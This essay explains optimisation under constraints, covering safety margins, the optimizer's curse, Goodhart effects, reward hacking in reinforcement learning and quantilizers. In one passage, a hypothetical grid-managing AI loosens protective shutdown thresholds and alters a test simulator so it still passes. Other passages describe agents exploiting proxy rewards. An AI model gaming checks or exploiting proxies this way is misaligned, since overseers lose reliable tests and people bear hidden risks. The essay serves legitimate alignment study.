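*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this inequality to reinforcement learning with a 2% limit on the probability of a violation. In 82 of 90 training runs, the agent ended below the limit. Violation rates settled well below 2%, which sacrificed some reward. On two of the three tasks, the paper attributes the extra caution to the inequality itself. On the third, most agents were also more cautious than the inequality required.

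### The most probable point of failure

Most designs have several uncertain quantities, and there is rarely a formula for the probability that some combination of them breaks a limit. Random simulation can estimate it, but a failure rate of one in a million takes about a million simulations to produce a single failure. Deb, Gupta and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability-Based Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, describe a common shortcut, the *first-order reliability method*:

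1. Measure each uncertain quantity in standard deviations from its average, so that the design as specified sits at the origin.
2. Find the point on the limit that is closest to the origin. This is the *most probable point* of failure, because a normal distribution makes combinations less likely the further they are from the origin.
3. Use the distance to that point as the reliability index β, and treat the limit as flat there. The probability of failure is then the chance that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its average.

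Suppose the drawing specifies a 4.5 mm plate, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The thickness that the plate needs also varies, because the load does, with an average of 4 mm and a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. If u₁ and u₂ are the two errors in standard deviations, the plate is at its limit when:

4.5 + 0.1u₁ = 4 + 0.2u₂

The point on this line closest to the origin is u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 2, which means a 4.4 mm plate under a load that needs 4.4 mm. Its distance from the origin is √5, or 2.24, so about 1.3% of plates fail. Because u₂ is larger in magnitude than u₁, an unusually heavy load contributes more to a typical failure than an unusually thin plate does.

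### What reliability costs in a car and a truss

Deb and colleagues applied these methods to a car hit from the side. They chose the thickness of seven parts to minimise weight, subject to ten limits on the injuries to a crash-test dummy and the speed at which parts of the car moved inwards. For example, the dummy's ribs could bend by at most 32 mm. The thicknesses varied with a standard deviation of 0.03 or 0.05 mm, and the material properties and the height and position of the barrier also varied.

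The paper plots the weights but does not list them. The table gives rough values calculated from the paper's formulas, with a margin of β standard deviations on each limit.

| Reliability index β | Chance of meeting each active limit | Weight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23.6 | – |
| 1 | 84.1% | 24.4 | 3% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 25.5 | 8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 29 | 23% |

Deb and colleagues found that the weight climbs faster above a reliability index of about 1.5, and they advise against asking for more reliability than necessary. Up to an index of about 2, the best designs gain reliability from thicker cross members and a thicker reinforcement in the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors. Once these parts reach their maximum allowed thickness, any further reliability has to come from the pillar's inner panel and the side of the floor, which add more weight for the same protection.

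They also compared two ways to calculate reliability. Counting only the nearest limit made the cars look more reliable than they were, because most of the designs were close to two limits at once.

Moving the ordinary optimum inwards does not always give the best reliable design. In one test problem, the objective is highest at the tip of a narrow wedge of the feasible region and has a slightly lower peak in a wider corner. A design in the wedge has to move a long way inwards to get clear of both sides. Once the required reliability exceeds about 76%, the best design is near the wider corner. A standard method that starts from the ordinary optimum and adds margins found the right answer in only about 65% of 2,500 runs.

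Most and Will's example is a truss in which the stress in each bar must not exceed 30,000 pounds per square inch. They first applied a safety factor of 1.2, which lowered the limit to 25,000. The optimiser found a six-bar truss weighing 1,584 pounds, with every bar at the reduced limit. With realistic variation in the loads and the bars, the safety factor gave five of the bars a margin of only about 1.75 standard deviations.

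Most and Will wanted fewer than one failure in a million, so they lowered the limit to 18,000 and optimised again. The new truss weighed 2,200 pounds, 39% more. A detailed simulation put its failure rate at about 3 in 10 million, which corresponds to a reliability index of 4.98. The first-order method gave an index of 9.70 for the same truss, which would make failure practically impossible. Because each bar had its own stress limit, the truss could fail at several points, and the method had converged on an unimportant one.

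### The optimizer's curse

Errors in the model that predicts where the boundary lies can influence which design the optimiser selects, whereas manufacturing errors occur after that selection.

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model error. A pessimistic error makes a design look closer to breaking a limit than it is, so the optimiser may reject a good design. An optimistic error makes a design look safer than it is, so the optimiser may accept one that breaks the limit. When thinner designs are cheaper, an optimistic error also makes a design that is too thin look like good value.

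Suppose a manufacturer can choose between several alloys that cost the same per millimetre of thickness. A plate made from any of them needs to be 4 mm thick. A strength model estimates the thickness needed for each alloy, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The optimiser picks the alloy with the lowest estimate and sets the plate's thickness to that estimate. The factory makes every plate exactly as specified, so any error in thickness comes from the model.

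| Alloys compared | Average of the lowest estimate (mm) | Chance the plate is too thin | Chance with a 0.31 mm margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.92 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3.85 | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 3.80 | almost 100% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3.75 | almost 100% | 9.5% |

The model's predictions are right on average for every alloy, but its prediction for the one the optimiser picks is nearly always wrong. A margin that gives 99.9% reliability for a single alloy gives only about 90% when the optimiser has compared a hundred.

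*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, in which people who choose the option with the highest estimated value are, on average, disappointed. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimation error, which matches the 0.08 mm shortfall in the table.

The effect weakens when some options really are much better than others. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 if they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and zero. Late in a search, an optimiser usually compares designs that are almost equally good, which is when the effect is strongest.

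A model error affects every plate made to the same design, so a factory could produce a thousand plates that are all too thin. Manufacturing errors, by contrast, vary from plate to plate. A new, independent test of the chosen alloy would probably reveal the model error, because the alloy was not chosen using that test's results.

A statistical remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before choosing. Suppose the alloys' true requirements vary around 4 mm with a standard deviation of s, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of σ. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is:

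4 + s²/(s² + σ²) × (model's estimate − 4)

If s and σ are equal, an estimate of 3.8 mm becomes 3.9 mm. If the alloys are all the same, s is zero and every estimate becomes 4 mm. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which builds on this idea. The correction is only as accurate as the assumptions about s and σ.

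Most and Will's truss may provide a real example of the curse. In one version, Most and Will saved time by estimating each candidate's margins from only 20 random samples. The resulting truss was lighter, at 2,153.5 pounds, but its failure rate was about 1.6 in a million, above the limit of one in a million. They point out that such small samples give inaccurate margins. The search probably favoured trusses whose margins looked larger than they were.

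*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) tested a rule for choosing between strategies with uncertain costs. Random errors of up to 30% led to worse choices but caused no violations. Consistent underestimates of cost were more harmful. Underestimates of up to 10% caused no violations, but the violation rate was 0.7% when costs were underestimated by 30% and 33.1% when they were underestimated by 50%.

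In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), errors in a motion planner's estimated distances from its limits made it too cautious. When the distances were exact but its model had the wrong speed, the planner reached its goal but broke limits in three of five runs.

### Structures that fail in two ways at once

Optimisation can also make a structure more sensitive to errors, as the engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned in the 1970s. A column made of many thin bars can buckle as a whole or in its individual bars. If the whole column would buckle first, an optimiser can move material from the bars to the overall shape until both kinds of buckling occur at the same load, which in theory wastes no material.

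But when the two loads are close, the two kinds of buckling can reinforce each other. A slight bend in the column puts extra load on some of the bars, and once those bars start to buckle, the column bends further. The real column may then collapse at a load well below the one calculated for a perfectly straight column.

Even tiny imperfections matter in a common type of unstable buckling, because the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection's size. If an imperfection reduces strength by 1%, one ten times as large reduces it by about 4.6%, and one a tenth as large still reduces it by about 0.2%. The manufacturer therefore has to make parts far more precisely to recover most of the lost strength.

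In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico, Hunt and colleagues looked for this effect in real structures. They used a program based on simple buckling theory to design aluminium panels with stiffening ribs, then compressed five of the panels until they collapsed. In all five, the final failure showed significant interaction between different kinds of buckling.

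Separate margins on the two buckling loads do not remove this problem, because they do not account for the interaction. The designer could instead require the two loads to be well apart, or include realistic imperfections in the optimiser's model.

### Airfoils tuned to a few conditions

An optimiser can respond only to the conditions in its model. Drela (1998) demonstrated this in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* with the wing of Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. He adjusted the wing's cross-section, or airfoil, to reduce drag. The first run calculated drag at only one lift coefficient, a scaled measure of the wing's lift.

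With 40 free parameters, drag at the lift Drela optimised for fell by about 16%, based on the drag values in Drela's chapter. Air flowing over this kind of wing separates from the surface and reattaches further back, leaving a bubble of slow air that causes drag. The optimised airfoil had a small bump that filled the bubble. But the bubble moves when the lift changes, and the bump then increased drag. The more parameters Drela allowed, the narrower the range of lift over which drag fell.

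Calculating drag at two settings gave an airfoil with two bumps, and calculating it at six settings gave an airfoil with six. The one-bump and two-bump airfoils were worse in practice than the original, which Drela had designed by traditional methods. The six-bump airfoil was slightly better over part of the range, but some of its curves would have been hard to build.

Drela concluded that the number of conditions tested has to grow in proportion to the number of design parameters, since each new parameter lets the optimiser exploit smaller features of the airflow. Optimising a jet airfoil for a single speed made its drag much worse at lower speeds, but optimising it for four speeds gave what Drela considered an attractive improvement on the original.

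### Violations between checked points

The same thing can happen with constraints if the program checks them at only a few points. Wiedemann and colleagues repeated their experiment with the curve that must never slope downwards, using a more flexible network built from sine waves. The curve this network produces can change direction more sharply between neighbouring points.

With the more flexible network, the penalty fell almost to zero during training, but the curve still sloped downwards between the 200 points where the penalty applied. The paper calls this "constraint-grid overfitting". All ten runs ended with violations, at an average of 1.6% of the 10,000 points used for the final check. The worst downward slope in a run averaged 0.38, compared with about 0.0003 for the less flexible network. Someone who looked only at the penalty would have concluded that the constraint was satisfied.

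Their own method had no violations at the 10,000 points in any of the ten runs. Its average error on the data was 0.071, compared with 0.068 for the penalty.

Checking more points helps, but less so as the number of inputs grows. In another experiment, Wiedemann and colleagues trained networks to fit convex functions with two to five inputs, checking 10,000 new points at every training step. That is equivalent to a 100 by 100 grid with two inputs, but only about six points along each direction with five. The penalty method's worst violation was about 0.002 with two inputs and 0.02 with three. With four or five inputs, every run had violations, both with the penalty and with their own method.

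Checking a constraint on a fine grid does not prove that it holds everywhere. Some networks satisfy a constraint everywhere by design, such as those whose output never falls as their input rises. Wiedemann and colleagues recommend such networks where they exist, which is for only a few simple kinds of constraint.

### Who sets the margin

A small margin raises the objective by roughly the margin times the Lagrange multiplier λ. The plate's multiplier is 0.5, so a margin of 0.31 mm raises the objective by about 0.15. Because the margin has no other effect on the objective, the optimiser will not add it unless someone states the required reliability or includes a penalty for failures in the objective.

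Suppose each plate that is too thin costs the manufacturer C. The expected total cost is then:

0.5x + C × (probability that the plate is too thin)

With a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, the best thickness is 4.27 mm if a failure costs 5, 4.35 mm if it costs 50 and 4.41 mm if it costs 500. A tenfold mistake about the cost of failure therefore changes the best thickness by less than 0.1 mm. A mistake about the variation matters more, because if the standard deviation is really 0.2 mm and a failure costs 50, the best thickness rises from 4.35 mm to 4.65 mm. The manufacturer would probably gain more from measuring its plates carefully than from debating the cost of a failure.

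Specialists usually decide how much variation to plan for. In *Robust Design Optimization via Failure Domain Bounding*, Crespo, Kenny and Giesy acknowledge that this choice may be fairly arbitrary, and suggest calculating how far the uncertain quantities can move from their expected values before the design breaks a limit. This distance is zero for any design with an active constraint. A manager who does not trust the specialists' estimate can still use the distance to compare designs.

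Margins can also add up to more caution than intended. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that returns to standard care when it cannot show that a new policy is safe enough. If the overall limit on violations is 5% and the method sets aside 1% for each of four estimated quantities, only 1% is left. With a very strict limit, the method may keep returning to standard care and never try a better policy.

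If the optimiser uses a quadratic penalty, the margin also has to cover the amount by which the optimised plate falls short of the limit. Raising the limit from 4 to 4.31 mm with a penalty weight of 1 gives a plate of only 4.06 mm, and about 28% of plates would still be too thin. To get a 4.31 mm plate, the manufacturer would have to enter a limit of 4.56 mm.

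## What Goodhart's law adds when the objective is a proxy

A margin guards against a plate thinner than 4 mm, but it does not correct a cost formula that leaves something out. Suppose again that repairs cost 18/x, but the optimiser minimises only the price of the steel, 0.5x.

| Thickness (mm) | Proxy: steel | True cost: steel and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.80 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
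| 4 | 2.00 | 6.50 |
| 3.75 | 1.88 | 6.68 |

Thinning the plate from 10 mm to 6 mm lowers both costs. Between 6 mm and 4 mm, the steel cost keeps falling but the true cost rises, even though all these plates meet the limit. This is *over-optimisation*, which differs from breaking the limit, a failure that starts only below 4 mm.

The two failures need different remedies. A heavier penalty, an adaptive multiplier or a margin can stop the plate from breaking its limit. But a method that enforced the limit perfectly would still produce a 4 mm plate with a true cost of 6.5. A 2 mm margin would happen to give the best plate, but only someone who already knew about the repairs would choose that margin.

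### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures that Goodhart's law describes into four kinds, which it calls Goodhart effects.

*Regressional* effects occur because choosing the best proxy score also selects for errors in the proxy, as in the optimizer's curse. They affect every imperfect proxy to some degree and don't involve a boundary.

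*Extremal* effects occur when optimisation reaches designs unlike those people had in mind, or had data on, when they chose the proxy. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose the manufacturer has repair records only for plates between 8 and 10 mm thick, and draws a straight line through the repair costs at those two thicknesses. Within that range, the line is never wrong by more than about 0.03. But for a 4 mm plate it predicts a repair cost of 3.15, when the true cost is 4.5. If the manufacturer uses the line in the cost formula, the cheapest allowed plate is 4 mm thick, far outside the range of the records.

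The other cause is a change of regime, where the relationship changes past some point. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. This cause is the one that Manheim and Garrabrant explicitly link to reaching a boundary. Their boundary separates two regimes and need not be a limit on the design, though it can coincide with one. The 4 mm limit might mark the point where plates start to burst instead of wearing out slowly.

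*Causal* effects occur when an action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A company might use a model of wind speed to choose a site for windmills, but enough windmills would slow the wind and make the model wrong. A teacher who alters test scores raises the proxy without affecting learning.

*Adversarial* effects involve other people with their own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Causal and adversarial effects can occur anywhere in the feasible region.

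### A proxy that works until it reaches the boundary

In the online post *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth looks for a simple model in which optimising almost the right objective gives a worse result than not optimising at all. The discussion below the post produced one. The true objective is to maximise x + y, and a design is allowed if it lies inside or on a circle of radius 1:

maximise x + y subject to x² + y² ≤ 1

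But y is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises x alone. The table shows a search that starts at x = 0.3 and y = 0.8.

| x (proxy) | y | x + y (true objective) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Inside |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Reaches the boundary |
| 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 | On the boundary |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | On the boundary |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.24 | On the boundary |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | On the boundary |

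Inside the circle, the search can raise x without changing y, so the true objective rises too. On the boundary, raising x further requires lowering y. The true objective still rises until x and y are equal, where it peaks at √2, or about 1.414. The search continues to (1, 0), where the true objective is 1, lower than at the start.

The last gains in the proxy also reduce y the most per unit gained. Raising x from 0.96 to 1 adds 0.04 to the proxy and removes 0.28 from y. An optimiser that stopped at 96% of the highest possible x would finish with an x + y of 1.24 instead of 1.

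A reply in the discussion points out that x looks like a good proxy because designs can lie inside the circle. If every design had to lie exactly on it, people would see the trade-off between x and y from the start.

Wentworth suspects that most real systems start at the boundary, because people have usually already made the changes that improve everything at once. His example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to install, because machines affect the value of the output only through the number of nails. It is a bad proxy for choosing the mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but also smaller ones.

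Pursuing the proxy may help for a while, even at the boundary. For example, a factory that makes too few nails because of needless perfectionism would benefit from a higher target, up to a point.

### Attributes that the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in a comment on the website Edge.org in November 2014. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considers a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables, and warns that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. (AI safety researchers call a closely related problem *edge instantiation*.)

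The word "often" matters because an optimiser has no reason to change a variable unconnected to its objective. For example, it will not paint the plate an extreme colour to save steel. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post about Russell's remark, suggests that the remark is likely to hold when the objective pushes the variables it depends on to unusual values, but may not hold when those variables only need to reach ordinary values.

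Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty can make an optimiser cautious, but only about risks to its own objective. In the circle example, an optimiser unsure where the boundary lay might stop at x = 0.95, but it would still have no reason to protect y.

#### When any omission becomes costly

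Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's claim. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute.
- All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so raising any of them uses some of it.
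- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with every attribute that it includes.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be, or grows without limit.

The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. The best plate was on its boundary for the same reason.

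Driving an omitted attribute to its lowest value may do little harm if that value is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers the harmful case. It requires that, for any level of utility, the allowed states with at least that utility form a bounded region. They explain that this roughly means a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility below any given level.

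Suppose two attributes, a and b, share a budget of 10, so that a + b ≤ 10, and the person's utility is −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ. Each extra unit of an attribute adds half as much utility as the one before. The best split is 5 and 5, with a utility of −0.06. If the robot maximises only a, the result depends on how far b can fall.

| Lowest possible b | Final a | Final b | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
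| −5 | 15 | −5 | −32 |
| −10 | 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

If utility were a + b, the robot would still drive b to its minimum, but each unit lost from b would add a unit to a, and utility would stay at 10. The theorem's condition fails in this case because the states with a utility of 10 extend without limit. The harm therefore comes from diminishing returns as well as from the omission.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system raises both to 7.07 and the other two fall to zero, which reduces total utility to 14.1. The loss is limited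 in this example because a strongly negative attribute would also have a large square, leaving less of the 100 for revenue and engagement quality.

#### Changing the proxy along the way

If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when the person's utility does. But that is hard to do without a full list of the attributes.

The person can also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest including whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resource. In the earlier example, if a is 8 and b is 2, the person asks for more b until the split is even, which raises utility from −0.25 to −0.06, and then turns the robot off. The guarantee requires a robot that does not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. If the robot might lower omitted attributes for almost no gain in the proxy, the safest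 choice is to turn it off immediately.

### How much an objective would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a safe objective must contain. They study a highly capable AI system that maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. In one example, the system manages an electricity grid's software, and its objective is based on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. The system could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator so that it still passed the tests.

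Designers could forbid both tactics once they knew about them, but there may be too many such tactics to list. For the system's average performance to stay above a safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about what people want:

D/p

Here p is the probability, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable system could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the performance expected from maximising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p accounts for the need for a contingency plan, because many of the safe outcomes an objective could specify will turn out to be unreachable.

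If the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective gives about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the proxy for a coding agent would need millions or billions of terabytes, because they assume that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within known groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People's preferences probably have much more structure than that, and the paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work.

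### Goodhart effects in reinforcement learning

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that something very like the circle example occurs in reinforcement learning. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. To compare policies, the researchers record how often each one takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for its action.

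The reward is therefore a linear function of the frequencies. The possible frequencies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces like a cut gemstone but usually with many more dimensions. Finding the best policy is then a linear programming problem, so at least one best policy lies at a corner. Nobody has to state the constraints, because the environment determines which frequencies are possible.

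The true reward and the proxy each define a direction through this shape. Suppose the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees and training follows the steepest route up the proxy.

1. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, so the true reward rises as well.
2. At a face, the path turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. The true reward may keep rising or start to fall.
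3. The path turns again at each new face. Each turn makes the proxy rise more slowly and increases the risk that the true reward will fall.

The true reward can fall along a face only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the direction straight out of the face. In the circle example, the true reward, x + y, points 45 degrees away from the proxy, x. As the search slides towards (1, 0), the outward direction turns towards the x direction. The angle between them shrinks to 45 degrees at (0.707, 0.707), where x + y starts to fall.

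#### How often the true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, counting drops of any size. It fell more when the proxy was further from the true reward, and less when the agent gave little weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% figure applies to randomly generated rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often a carefully designed reward will fail.

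#### Stopping early

An agent that stops training at the right moment avoids the fall. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when:

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

Once this holds, further training would lower at least one reward within θ of the proxy, and that reward might be the true one.

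In the circle example, the proxy has length 1 and its gain per unit of distance along the boundary equals y, so the rule stops the search on the boundary once y is below sin θ. The result of a search that starts at (0.3, 0.8) depends on the assumed limit.

| Assumed limit on the angle | Stopping point | x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | (0.866, 0.5) | 1.366 |
| 45° | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.414 |
| 60° | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 |

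The true angle is 45 degrees, so a limit of 45 gives the best possible result. A limit of 60 stops the search too early, when it first reaches the boundary. A limit of 30 is too low and lets the true objective fall.

In the experiments, the rule always prevented the fall but often lost a lot of true reward. The table shows the average and median losses, given as a range where two ways of applying optimisation pressure produced different figures.

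| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random network | 10% | 0.1% |

In about four fifths of the original experiments, the true reward would not have fallen even without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a fall is essential. If the assumed limit on the angle is too small, the rule may give no protection. Designers who can occasionally measure the true reward, for example by asking experts, can use the results to estimate the angle. They could also use the stopping point as a sign that they need more information about the true reward.

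### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* weakens the optimisation by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

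A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* of actions that people already trust, such as the designs that experienced engineers produce. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose engineers choose plates x mm thick, where x is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 12. The proxy is the price of steel, and the true cost also includes 18/x for repairs.

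| Fraction q | Range of thickness (mm) | Average price of steel | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4–12 | 4.0 | 6.47 |
| 50% | 4–8 | 3.0 | 6.12 |
| 10% | 4–4.8 | 2.2 | 6.30 |
| Only the cheapest | 4 | 2.0 | 6.50 |

The full optimiser does slightly worse than the engineers, but choosing at random from the cheaper half of the engineers' designs does better than either. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimising a proxy weakly enough can be better than not optimising at all, even if the proxy carries very little information.

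#### A bound on harm

A quantilizer also limits harm that the proxy leaves out. Picking from the top tenth of the base distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely as before. More generally, it makes an action at most 1/q times as likely, so for any harm that is never negative:

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution)/q

Suppose one in 10,000 of the engineers' designs has a hidden flaw. Even if all the flawed designs are among the cheapest, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks one at most 0.1% of the time. With q = 0.1% the bound rises to 10%, and with q = 0.01% it reaches 100%, which gives no protection.

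Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected proxy score with the same guarantee against every possible pattern of harm. A commenter on *Explained simply*, a post about quantilizers, considers this theorem more important than the idea of staying close to a safe policy, which language-model training already uses in another form.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends the approach for systems that learn from a teacher, arguing that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. A base distribution of careless engineers' designs would give a much weaker bound.

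Long sequences of decisions are harder to protect. If a system picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions under an assumption about how harm builds up, and gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

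### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Some people object that an imperfect proxy is often safe to maximise. In John Maxwell's version of this argument, quoted in *Constructing Goodhart*, the proxy is the true objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size. The designs with the highest proxy scores then tend to have both high noise and high true value, so maximising the proxy is still the best policy.

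This is correct for normally distributed noise. Suppose true values and errors are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True value then makes up half of any proxy score, on average. The table shows what happens when an optimiser picks the highest score.

| Designs compared | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
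| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The winning design's true value is, on average, lower than its proxy score, but comparing more designs still improves the true value of the one chosen, so this regressional effect is no reason to stop early. The result can differ when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution would predict.

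The error must also be unrelated to the search. In the circle example, the error is y, which is unrelated to x in the interior but falls as x rises along the boundary. An error can therefore look harmless in the designs people have already tried and become harmful once the optimiser reaches a limit.

A stronger guarantee holds if the proxy is never wrong by more than δ anywhere in the feasible region. The proxy then overrates the chosen design by at most δ and underrates the best one by at most δ, so the chosen design is at most 2δ worse than the best. For plates between 4 and 10 mm, repairs cost between 1.8 and 4.5. Adding a constant 3.15 to the price of steel doesn't change which plate is chosen, and it gives a proxy that is never wrong by more than 1.35. The loss is therefore at most 2.7, and the actual loss is 0.5.

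But δ has to be small compared with what the best design gains. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should reach a goal worth a large reward, M, and can pass through a useful intermediate state on the way. The proxy wrongly adds a reward of M/20 for each step in that state. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If each attempt takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns only M/1,000 per step on average. Staying in the intermediate state earns fifty times as much under the proxy, so the agent never goes on to the goal.

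## When the forbidden region is described incompletely

The 4 mm limit rules out thin plates but not plates full of holes. This does not matter while thickness is the only thing the optimiser can change. If it can also cut steel away, the cheapest allowed design may be a 4 mm plate with so many holes that it is too weak to use. If the manufacturer adds a penalty for round holes, the optimiser might cut square ones instead.

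Alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, has two arguments about this problem in systems with far more options than a plate designer has.

### Edge instantiation

*Edge instantiation* is the tendency for the outcome that scores highest on a formal goal to be an extreme that the goal's author did not picture. It is related to Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. Suppose a system's goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. The goal's author pictures happy people, but the system may get the highest count by making vast numbers of microscopic smiling faces, because more of them fit in the same space.

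In another example, from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, someone tells a system to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add about four buckets of water and stop. Instead, it floods the workplace. The table compares these two plans under three versions of the goal.

| Goal | Four buckets | Flooding the workplace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much water as possible | 4 buckets | 4,000 buckets | Flood |
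| The highest chance of at least four buckets | 99.9% | 99.99% | Flood |
| Any plan with at least a 99.9% chance | Acceptable | Acceptable | Either |

Capping the goal at four buckets does not help if the system maximises its chance of success. A machine might break down or someone might remove some water, so refilling the cauldron again and again makes success slightly more likely.

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough, as in the last row. It might add four buckets and stop, but flooding is just as acceptable to it. Its choice depends on how it comes up with plans. If any part of that process maximises something, even free disk space, the system may favour an extreme plan. The satisficer could also build a second system that maximises, since that would be good enough too. A quantilizer has more protection because it picks at random from actions that people already trust.

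### Nearest unblocked strategy

If the cauldron's owner forbade the system to move more than 50 kg of material, the system might build small machines to carry the water instead. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a wiki article on AI alignment, describes the general pattern. When people penalise a system's best plan, the next-best plan may be the most similar one that avoids the penalty.

Suppose that holes of any shape make the 4 mm plate too weak, and that round holes are slightly cheaper to cut than other shapes. The table shows what happens when the manufacturer penalises only round holes.

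| Design | Cost | With a penalty of 0.01 | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round holes | 1.20 | 1.21 | 2.20 | 1,001.20 |
| Square holes | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Slots | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Solid plate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

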